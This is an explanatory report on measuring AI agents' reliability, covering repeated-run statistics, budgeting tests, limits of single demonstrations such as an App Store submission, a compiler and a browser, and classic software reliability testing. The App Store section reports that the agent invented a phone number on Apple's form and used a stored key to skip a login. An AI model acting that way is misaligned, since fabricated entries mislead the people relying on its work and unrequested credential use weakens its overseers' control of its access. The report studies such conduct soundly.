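| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 tasks (71%) | 231 tasks (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 tasks (94%) | 68 tasks (13%) |

Claude Opus 5 passed 48% of the tasks 20 times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, its chance of doing so on any given task would have been 0.03%.

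Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Claude Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed every time. It also had more tasks that it never passed (106 against 45). A company could find out which tasks Claude Opus 5 can't do and give them to a person. GPT-5.4 can do almost all of the tasks, but it fails some of the time on 334 of them, so someone would have to keep checking its work.

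The table uses counts because the paper's pass^20 figures seem to mix two methods. The figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the share of tasks it passed every time, 241 out of 507. For Kimi-K3, the researchers raised each task's observed success rate to the power 20, which gives 17.6%, while counting gives 13.4%. They prefer using the power because it still distinguishes between models that rarely pass a task every time.

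A perfect record can also overstate an agent's reliability. An agent that succeeds in 86% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 20 in a row. Small faults in the test can also prevent many perfect records. If the verifier wrongly failed 1% of good runs, a flawless agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 82% of tasks.

The simulated customers could have a similar effect, since they word their replies differently from run to run and sometimes make things up. Li and colleagues used language models to check 1,000 conversations for each tested model, and the checkers flagged 53 customer replies to GPT-5.4 and nine to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined across all tested models. But if even one run in 40 failed for this reason, a flawless agent would pass all 20 runs on only about 60% of tasks. Part of the gap between the two models may therefore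 come from the simulated customers.

High pass@20 scores are of little use for this kind of work because failed attempts can leave errors in the records. In 43% of the failed runs analysed, the agent had wrongly changed records. Nineteen failures followed by a success would count as a pass in a test that starts each run with fresh records, but in a real company's accounts, any wrong changes from the failures would remain.

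### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Repeating identical runs measures only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a broader definition from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It covers whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with changes, can predict when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it fails.

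| Quality | Main formula | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ | Ran each of $T$ tasks five times; $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeeded on task $t$ |
| Robustness | $\min(A_{\text{changed}}/A_{\text{normal}},\,1)$ | Compared accuracy under normal conditions with accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording |
| Predictability | $1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(c_i-y_i)^2$ | Asked the agent how confident it was ($c_i$, from 0 to 1) and compared this with the result ($y_i$, 0 or 1) |
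| Safety | $1-P(\text{violation})\times E(\text{severity})$ | Had a language model look for broken rules and grade how serious each violation was |

The consistency score also covers how much the agent's actions and costs vary from run to run. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays separate because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

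The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 research tasks from the GAIA test and the 26 airline customer service tasks left after an audit of the answer key. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on GAIA.

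Newer models broke fewer rules and estimated their overall success rate more realistically, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at telling which tasks they had failed. Most models coped well with tool faults, but several did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Part of the gap between reliability and accuracy may come from the formulas. An agent that fails every time gets the maximum score of 1 for consistency of outcomes. An agent whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% on every task has an underlying consistency of 0.36 both before and after. Several robustness scores were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. Using only five runs can also raise the consistency score, so an agent whose results were coin flips would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

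The safety formula can also rate an agent that does severe damage as safer than one that breaks minor rules. With the researchers' weights, an agent that deletes a database in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, while one that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks scores 0.975. Keeping safety out of the overall average doesn't fix this.

Rabanser and colleagues list other limitations. They used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, a language model judged safety, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. They also set the models' randomness to zero where they could, and they say this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting randomness to zero didn't reduce the variation between runs, so this effect isn't certain. For one model, it cut the score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises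 against changing the setting just to get steadier scores. The tester should use whatever setting the company will use.

### Would a better agent make these measures unnecessary?

Making agents more capable may not be enough to make them consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent, but they point out that today's agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 on Thinkingbox-Bench support this.

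The objection has some merit, though, because reliability and capability improved together between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5. Average success on that benchmark rose from 32% to 67%, and the number of tasks passed all 20 times rose from 70 to 241. But GPT-6 Astra passed far more tasks all 20 times than GPT-5.4 did, despite a lower average, so a company that needs dependable work would rank the two wrongly if it compared only their averages.

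Long unattended work also requires very high success rates. To have a 90% chance of getting 20 incidents right in a row, an agent must handle each one correctly 99.5% of the time. At 98%, the chance falls to 67%. A test that reports only average accuracy could easily miss this difference.

Consistency isn't always worth the effort, as Rabanser and colleagues also note. Two builds of the invoice service can use different code if both read invoices correctly, but it matters a great deal to the company that the agent responds to a full queue in the same safe way every time.

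### Dividing a fixed budget

How to spend the budget depends on what the company wants to know. To estimate the mean error rate of an agent's builds, the tester can use a standard result from survey sampling. If a build costs $c_B$ and checking one invoice costs $c_I$, the best number of invoices per build is

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_B}{c_I}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}.$$

Suppose that a build costs \$100, checking an invoice costs \$1 and the budget is \$5,000. With the variances from the earlier example, the formula gives about 54 invoices per build, which leaves enough money for 32 builds:

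| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 build, 4,900 invoices | 4.0 points |
| 10 builds, 400 different invoices each | 1.3 points |
| 32 builds, 54 different invoices each | 0.9 points |
| 40 builds, the same 1,000 invoices for all | 0.6 to 0.9 points |

The last design is probably the best. Most of the checking cost is the clerks' time, and once they have worked out the right answers for 1,000 invoices, a program can compare any number of builds with them. Sharing the invoices adds some uncertainty, because an unusually hard sample would be hard for every build, and 0.9 points is the worst case. But the tester gets a fairly precise error rate for each build and can see which ones are bad. With 54 invoices, a typical build would make only two or three errors, so it would be hard to tell a bad build from an unlucky one. The agent must not receive any results between builds, or the invoices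 would no longer be held out.

The tester won't know the variance between builds in advance. A pilot with five builds gives a rough idea, but the true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if the error rates follow a bell curve. Starting with ten builds would be safer, with more added if their error rates differ widely.

If the company is choosing an agent for fifty different projects, 40 builds from the invoice brief would be little evidence of how the agent would perform on the other 49. The variance of the estimated average performance then has a further term, the variance between tasks divided by the number of tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) shows that, for a fixed total number of runs, this estimate is most precise with as many tasks as possible and few runs of each. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread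 evenly from 0 to 100%, attempting every task a second time reduces the variance by a third, while using the same number of runs to attempt twice as many tasks once each halves it.

However, one run per task can't show whether the agent would succeed again. A reasonable compromise is to make two builds for each of many briefs, then add more builds for the few kinds of project where a failure would be expensive.

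Comparing two agents takes more builds than people might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between their mean error rates, the number of builds needed from each agent is about

$$b=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_B^2}{\delta^2},$$

if each build's error rate is measured precisely. With a standard deviation of 4 points, finding a difference of 3 points takes 28 builds from each agent. Bjarnason and colleagues did the same calculation for repeated passes through their 500 repair tasks. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes nine passes for each agent to detect a difference of 2 points, and 36 to detect a difference of 1.

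For a ranking of several agents, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a formula for the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho_1}{1+(n-1)\rho_1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of builds per agent and $\rho_1$ is the share when $n = 1$. If the agents' true error rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and error rates across builds by the same agent have a standard deviation of 4 points, $\rho_1$ is 4/(4 + 16), or 20%. A ranking based on one build from each agent would then mostly reflect luck. With ten builds each, the share rises to 71%.

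Both agents should get the same briefs and invoices, so that the comparison depends less on how hard those happen to be. Testers can use existing software, such as the library *evalci* (2026), to calculate clustered standard errors and the sample sizes needed for comparisons.

Repeated short runs are affordable for many organisations. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models from 2025 for about \$40,000, a little under \$2 a run (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2026). At that price, 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks would cost nearly \$19,000 per model. Full builds that take hours will usually cost more per attempt, which is probably why so few researchers repeat them.

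The same researchers found that some providers replace the model behind a service without telling customers. Builds made over several months may therefore come from different agents under the same name. The tester should make the builds within a few days, alternate between the agents being compared, and start every build in a fresh environment with no notes or files from earlier attempts.

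## What does a single successful demonstration establish?

Full builds are expensive, so a company may have to judge an agent by one. Suppose a vendor shows the company a recording in which its agent builds the invoice service, deploys it and enters 50 invoices correctly. If the recording is genuine, the agent can do the job under those conditions, with whatever help it had and whatever the vendor spent. The company still doesn't know whether the agent would succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten.

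### From one success to a success rate

One success in one attempt gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 5% on an agent's success rate, because an agent with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in that attempt. If an agent succeeds in all of $n$ independent attempts, the bound is $0.05^{1/n}$, so ten successes in ten attempts raise it to 74%.

A Bayesian calculation looks more encouraging, but much of the encouragement comes from the starting assumption. A *uniform prior* treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand. After one success, the probability density of the success rate $p$ is $2p$, which has a mean of

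$$\int_0^1 p\cdot 2p\,dp=\frac{2}{3}$$

and a 5th percentile of $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 22%. However, the uniform prior already had a mean of 50% before anyone ran the agent. Someone who expected a success rate of about 10% (with a prior proportional to $(1-p)^8$) would end up at only 18%.

Both calculations assume that the vendor would have shown the company the result even if the agent had failed. If the vendor made ten attempts and kept the best recording, that recording would reflect the agent's pass@10. An agent that succeeds on only 20% of attempts has a pass@10 of 89%.

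The table shows how much depends on what the vendor discloses:

| What the company knows | 95% lower bound | Mean (uniform prior) | 5th percentile (uniform prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, which succeeded | 5% | 67% | 22% |
| Ten attempts, at least one success | 0.5% | 54% | 11% |
| Ten attempts, exactly one success | 0.5% | 17% | 3% |
| Ten attempts, all successful | 74% | 92% | 76% |

If the company knows only that at least one of ten attempts worked, its estimate barely moves from the starting 50%.

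If ten companies each try the same thing once and only the successful one writes a blog post, readers are misled even though nobody was dishonest. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI-written research papers. A developer can submit many of them to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

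A single failure is just as weak as evidence about frequency, since it rules out only success rates above 95%. It also doesn't prove that the agent can't do the task, as a success would prove that it can, because a login page may have blocked the agent or the harness may have crashed. To learn more, the tester has to find the cause in the logs, remove any obstacle unrelated to the agent's ability, and try again.

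### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project to run and document demonstrations regularly. Its first experiment, published in April 2026, was the App Store one. It used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness that supports long-running tasks. The researchers kept the app simple because they were more interested in the steps around the programming, such as signing the app, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and dealing with its reviewers.

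The agent had wide permissions on a virtual Mac and its own GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The set-up cost about \$50 in model usage, on top of the eight hours of human work. The two dry runs stopped before submission, so the published success was the first attempt at the whole task, but the researchers had already debugged the set-up on most of the task.

In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The harness woke the agent every five minutes to check for news, so the wait accounted for all but about \$25 of the \$1,000 cost. Partway through the wait, without being asked to save money, the agent began handing the checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, and the running cost fell from \$35 an hour to \$3.

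People stepped in five times, and Kapoor and colleagues consider only one intervention avoidable. In that case, the agent had lost track of the Apple credentials and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored key that let it continue without logging in. The other interventions were needed because of Apple's rules or the set-up. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on some security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The researchers admit that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call, and a company whose invoice agent stopped overnight for the same reason would probably call it a failure.

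The researchers had told the agent that they would count unnecessary requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the phone number on Apple's form. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store page has a screenshot with formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so publication is a fairly weak test of quality.

This run shows that in early 2026 an agent could get a simple app through Apple's review almost by itself. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a rejection.

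### A compiler, a browser and a web framework

Three larger demonstrations from early 2026 drew much more attention. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an Anthropic project to build a compiler, which translates programs into instructions that a processor can run. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes a web browser built by agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, describes vinext, Cloudflare's reimplementation of a popular framework for building websites. Their accounts give these details:

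| | Compiler | Browser | vinext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Claude |
| Scale | 16 agents, two weeks | Hundreds of agents, about a week | More than 800 sessions, about a week |
| Cost | Just under \$20,000 | Not given | About \$1,100 |
| Main result | Builds Linux and passes 99% of most test suites | More than a million lines of code | Covers 94% of Next.js's programming interface |
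| People's part | Wrote the harness and tests | Designed the agents' roles and instructions | Chose the design and corrected the agent regularly |

The 99% describes the compiler that these agents produced, not their chance of producing another one as good.

Carlini acknowledges several faults in the compiler. It has to call GCC, an established free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The demonstration in the video also used GCC's tools to turn the compiler's output into a runnable program. The code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and new features frequently broke old ones.

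Carlini's account also shows how people can help agents without editing the code themselves. When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same faults and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini then wrote a test harness that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so each agent could work on different faults. The agents wrote the compiler, but they might not have got much further without this harness.

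Outside reactions to the compiler were mixed. Kapoor and colleagues mention a complaint that it couldn't handle "hello world", the traditional first program, out of the box. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was mostly impressed. Both reactions can be right, because a program can work well where its developers tested it and still fail on someone else's computer.

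Opinions of the browser changed within days. Two days after Lin published his account on 14 January, the programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code didn't compile, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had published no build instructions and hadn't said which version worked. By 19 January, Cursor had added instructions, and Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he had got the browser running on a Mac. Google's home page and his own site were legible, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button. He called the results very impressive.

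Willison doesn't say whether people or agents had fixed the build. If people did, the working browser is weaker evidence of what the agents could do alone. The cost is also unclear. Lin writes of "trillions of tokens" (the small pieces of text that models process), while Kapoor and colleagues estimate about three billion tokens and \$10,000 to \$50,000.

Lin mainly wanted to know whether hundreds of agents could work together for a long time. Fortune (2026) summed up the answer as "mostly yes". That is a reasonable description of the agents' persistence, but the run doesn't show that the job needed hundreds of agents. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that later that month, embedding-shapes directed a single agent for three days to write a much smaller browser that could display web pages. The two browsers aren't equivalent, but a team that credits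 its method for a success should at least try a simpler method on the same task.

Two Cloudflare employees described their project differently. In Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Dane Knecht, the technology chief, says no human hands were on the keyboard. Faulkner, who ran the project, says he made the architectural decisions, set the priorities and recognised when the AI was heading for a dead end. Both accounts can be true if the AI typed the code and Faulkner told it what to build, but anyone who heard only Knecht's would overestimate how independent the agent was.

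Faulkner called vinext experimental, although one customer was already using it on a live government site. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal describe how they then found 24 flaws with their security firm's AI scanner and checked each one by hand. They rated four as critical, including one that could give a visitor access to another visitor's session. The project's 2,000 or so tests had missed this flaw because they sent only one request at a time. Another flaw broke a Next.js rule against sharing stored responses between logged-in users. The rule was in neither the documentation nor the tests, so the agent had no specification to follow.

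Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also looked for flaws. Its chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Pedhapati and Jaiswal sell security testing, so all of them had reasons to publicise what they found. Still, Cloudflare fixed the flaws Pedhapati and Jaiswal had reported, which suggests it took the flaws seriously.

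Rewriting the framework may also have improved security. In May 2026, Cloudflare listed newly discovered flaws in the original software and said the latest vinext release had none of them (*WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities*, 2026).

### Two research questions

A later CRUX study shows what a tester can learn from failures. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, one question to each agent. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models, and the other was about detecting when a type of prediction model has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days, \$3,000 of model usage and rented computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers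 as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of hours of experiments and repairing faults on the rented machines. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

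Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, because $(1-0.78)^2$ is about 0.05. The researchers made five runs in total, but these weren't equivalent, since two were pilots and one used a different model. Even if they had been equivalent, the upper bound would be 45%.

The details of the failures are better evidence than their number. Both papers missed the standard by a wide margin, and the reviewers gave specific reasons. The researchers also repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. That agent spent its \$3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, although it found more realistic data. A fault in OpenClaw had reset the agent's session 14 times in one of the main runs and five times in the other, but the two papers were about equally poor, so the resets probably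 don't explain the failures.

Some doubts about the study remain. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Anthropic had also limited its strongest model's abilities in AI research, so the researchers couldn't properly test it. The study explains fairly convincingly why these agents failed in mid-2026, but gives only a rough idea of how often they would fail on other questions, and newer models may do better.

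### Demonstrations as early warnings

For Apple, it may not matter much whether an agent can publish apps reliably. If only 5% of attempts succeeded, a spammer paying \$25 per attempt would get a published app for about \$500 on average, provided checking on the reviews cost little and Apple didn't block the account. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it. Reliability matters more to the invoice company, because it needs its one service to work.

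Kapoor and colleagues make this their main case for *open-world evaluations*, which test an agent on one or a few long tasks in a real setting and are judged largely by reading its logs. They argue that an ability that now requires a large budget and some help may soon become widespread, so a demonstration gives companies and governments time to prepare. Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to this because few testers can afford to repeat a \$20,000 project hundreds of times, or to keep people available to help with hundreds of tasks.

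The history of the compiler offers some support. Carlini had set earlier models the same task. The first Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 then produced one that could compile Linux. Someone who saw only the Opus 4.5 result would have been right to expect a better one soon. But one demonstration can't show how long it will take for occasional success to become routine, which a company needs to know before it changes its plans.

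Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly. With so few runs, chance differences can be larger than the differences between agents, so the results can't be used to rank them. A single success under good conditions is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. Judging the work takes experts and a lot of time, and even careful readers miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself.

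The code for the compiler and the browser is also public now, so an agent with internet access that builds either one next year may copy it. Carlini avoided this problem by giving his agents no internet access, although the models had probably seen other compilers' code in training.

### Do testers choose tasks that are likely to succeed?

A team that wants an impressive result has good reason to pick a task that suits the agent. Faulkner says Next.js suited AI unusually well. It has extensive documentation, the agent could check its code against public tests, and an existing tool, Vite, did much of the hard work. He thinks the project would have gone much less well if any one of these had been missing. Carlini's agents had established test suites and could compare their compiler with GCC. Cursor's agents had the published standards for web pages. The invoice company has none of this, and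 some of its rules may be unwritten and known only to the accounts staff.

The objection undermines the inference from "an agent rebuilt Next.js" to "an agent could build our invoice service", which a vendor would like the company to draw, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the agents built. It also applies to some demonstrations more than others. Carlini, for example, chose a task that earlier models had failed, which someone looking for an easy success wouldn't do.

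Testers who expect failure can bias the choice the other way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they accept that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. To show how others saw the question, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Eleven collaborators answered a question about technical errors, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen.

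Recording predictions shows which results were surprising, but it doesn't make the choice of task fair. If the invoice company, as the buyer, writes the brief and the vendor agrees in advance to hand over the result whatever happens, the vendor can't pick a convenient task or hide a failure.

### What a demonstration must disclose

The tester should state the claim before the run starts. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the compiler and the browser partly because the developers hadn't made clear what they were testing. This criticism seems a little harsh on Carlini, who wrote that he wanted to find out what models could "just barely achieve". It fits the browser better, because many people had already judged the project as a browser by the time Lin explained to Willison that the aim was never to compete with Chrome.

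The number of attempts should come next. It isn't among the six recommendations Kapoor and colleagues make for open-world evaluations, although elsewhere in the paper they suggest reporting pass@k or the success rate for a given budget where possible. It should be a separate recommendation because the table at the start of this section shows how little a success establishes without it. The count should include pilots, abandoned runs and attempts with other models, with a description of what changed between attempts.

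A record of interventions should list who stepped in, when and why. It should include changes to the tests or the harness during the run, since Carlini's new test harness probably helped his agents more than a few direct hints would have. The tester should also publish the logs, the exact version of the product and instructions for running it. Without the logs, nobody would have known that the phone number in the App Store experiment was invented. Someone should check the logs for secrets before publishing them, because one of the agents in the research study saved an access token with its code.

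The cost of a working system should include failed attempts and people's time. If each attempt costs \$100 and one in five succeeds, a working system costs \$500 on average, plus the cost of paying someone to work out which attempt succeeded.

For the invoice service, the vendor might disclose that it made seven attempts in November with the same model, and that the recording shows one of the two that produced a working service. It might add that the seven attempts cost \$1,900 and took 11 hours of staff time, and that in the recorded attempt a person approved a login and later told the agent that the suppliers write dates with the day before the month. The company could then estimate a success rate of two in seven, with a 95% Wilson interval of 8% to 64%. It would also know that the agent in the recording hadn't worked out the date format by itself.

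## Why can testing before release not prove high reliability, and what can be added?

Suppose the company goes beyond a demonstration and tests the invoice service itself, with fresh invoices and careful clerks. It will soon find out if serious errors are common, but showing that they are very rare takes far more invoices. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ error-free trials. The exact number is

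$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Rate to rule out | Error-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence | The company's traffic (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 2½ years |

For systems that run continuously, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the equivalent figures in hours. Showing fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or nearly three and a half years on one machine.

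A service also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, it still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials.

### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the chance of failure stays constant, each kind of input is as common in testing as it will be in use, and the tester notices every failure. If clerks overlook half of the serious errors, 3,000 invoices in which they find none can rule out a rate of 1 in 500, but not 1 in 1,000.

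Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the tested one, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. Records of normal use won't contain that combination, so a new customer whose data occasionally contains it will see failures that nobody could have predicted from those records. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

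### The classic argument against relying on tests

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that is allowed to fail in only one of a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

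They also considered whether testers could save time by repairing the faults they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing and repair improve reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs improve the program less. In the paper's example of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes.

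Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. The invoice service is a bit like this, because it receives an invoice every four or five minutes on average. A tester could replay a year's emails much faster, though working out the right answers would be the bottleneck.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a similar point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* about progress since their first paper. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test environment and the verifier mattered more. They also reject the idea that testing has one fixed numerical limit for all software. The invoice company doesn't need aircraft reliability. It can realistically test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and perhaps 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in a million.

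### Can earlier evidence fill the gap?

The company may have other grounds for confidence, such as the agent's record on similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini show that this adds little. With a uniform prior, ten successes in ten projects give an expected chance of success on the next project of only 92%, the same as for the ten demonstrations earlier. Even this result holds only if the new project resembles the old ones and someone has established that the old systems met the standard.

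They also calculate that if a single system has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, someone with no prior opinion should put the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing at $t_0/(t_0+t)$. After 3,000 invoices without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures is about 75%.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets the company use a partial belief without inventing the rest. The company might be 75% sure that the serious error rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and have no opinion about how bad it might otherwise be. The method considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and takes the one that gives the worst forecast. With a result from Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the chance that the next $m$ invoices will be clean after $k$ clean ones is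 at least

$$\min_{x>\varepsilon}\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^{k+m}+(1-\theta)(1-x)^{k+m}}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^{k}+(1-\theta)(1-x)^{k}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is 0.75, $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, and $x$ is the error rate if the company's belief is wrong. For $k$ = 3,000 and $m$ = 1,000, the guaranteed chance is 88%, up from 68% before any testing. The value of $x$ that makes the chance lowest is about 1 in 2,400. If the rate were much higher, an error would probably have appeared in the 3,000 invoices. For a month of 10,000 invoices, the guaranteed chance falls to 32%.

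This gain is useful, but it depends on the 75%, which is hard to justify for an agent with a short track record. Clean results can even reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who suspects that the trials may not be independent. The assessor's confidence first rises as clean trials accumulate and then falls, because a very long clean run could also mean that the test cases are too easy or that the verifier misses failures.

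### Designing for failures that will happen

More practically, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose software-based shutdown system was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. This modest target was acceptable because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup without software.

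The invoice company could have its payment program hold any payment that doesn't match a purchase order, and require a person to approve new bank details. If the service made one serious error in 1,000 invoices and the check caught nine in ten of those errors, one error in 10,000 invoices would get through. But the company should measure the share of errors the check catches, not assume it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so a second language model reading the same scan of a crumpled invoice may make the same mistake. A purchase order is a better check because its information doesn't come from the scan.

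### When earlier trials stop counting

Littlewood and Wright also asked what should happen when the reactor software fails a test and engineers repair it. The original test required 4,602 demands without a failure, for 99% confidence. If the engineers repeat the same test after every repair, even a poor system will eventually pass by luck. The alternative rule gives some credit for the earlier trials, but assumes that the repair hasn't made the software worse. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must handle another 5,635 without failing, while after a failure on the 4,602nd, it must handle only 2,033 more.

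An agent that operates a service may change it much more often. If the agent edits the invoice program every week, each version handles only about 2,300 invoices. Even if a version handles all of them correctly, that only rules out error rates above about 1 in 770. No version handles enough invoices to establish an error rate below 1 in 1,000, however many years the service runs. The count also restarts if the provider quietly replaces the model that reads the invoices.

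Restarting every test after every change would be wasteful, though. What the tester needs to repeat depends on what the change could affect:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The program that reads invoices, including small repairs | All earlier tests, then a fresh random sample. The count of clean trials restarts |
| The model that reads invoices, or its instructions | The same, as if for a new service |
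| The model or harness of the operating agent | The tests of repairs, fault-free operation and reports |
| New suppliers or layouts | A new sample from the affected group, and new weights for the overall rate |
| New permissions for the agent | Tests of the actions they allow |
| The layout of the weekly report | A check of the report |

The table works only if the parts are separate. If the agent can edit the reading program while repairing the mailbox connection, any repair might affect how the service reads invoices. The company could prevent this by holding changes to the reading program for a monthly release, while still letting the agent restart the service and restore its settings freely.

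Jarmak recommends a similar separation for permissions. An agent's authority should expand one step at a time within each kind of action, and success with one kind shouldn't count as evidence for another. For example, a year of successful restarts wouldn't justify letting the agent delete records.

### What happened to agents' changes in real projects

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) gives some evidence of how often agents' changes go wrong after people accept them. It covers changes by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. Of 4,505 accepted changes with a full 30 days of history, 4.5% needed a later fix that people or a language model confirmed was for that change. In the period when agents and people could be compared, 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of people's needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times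 as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

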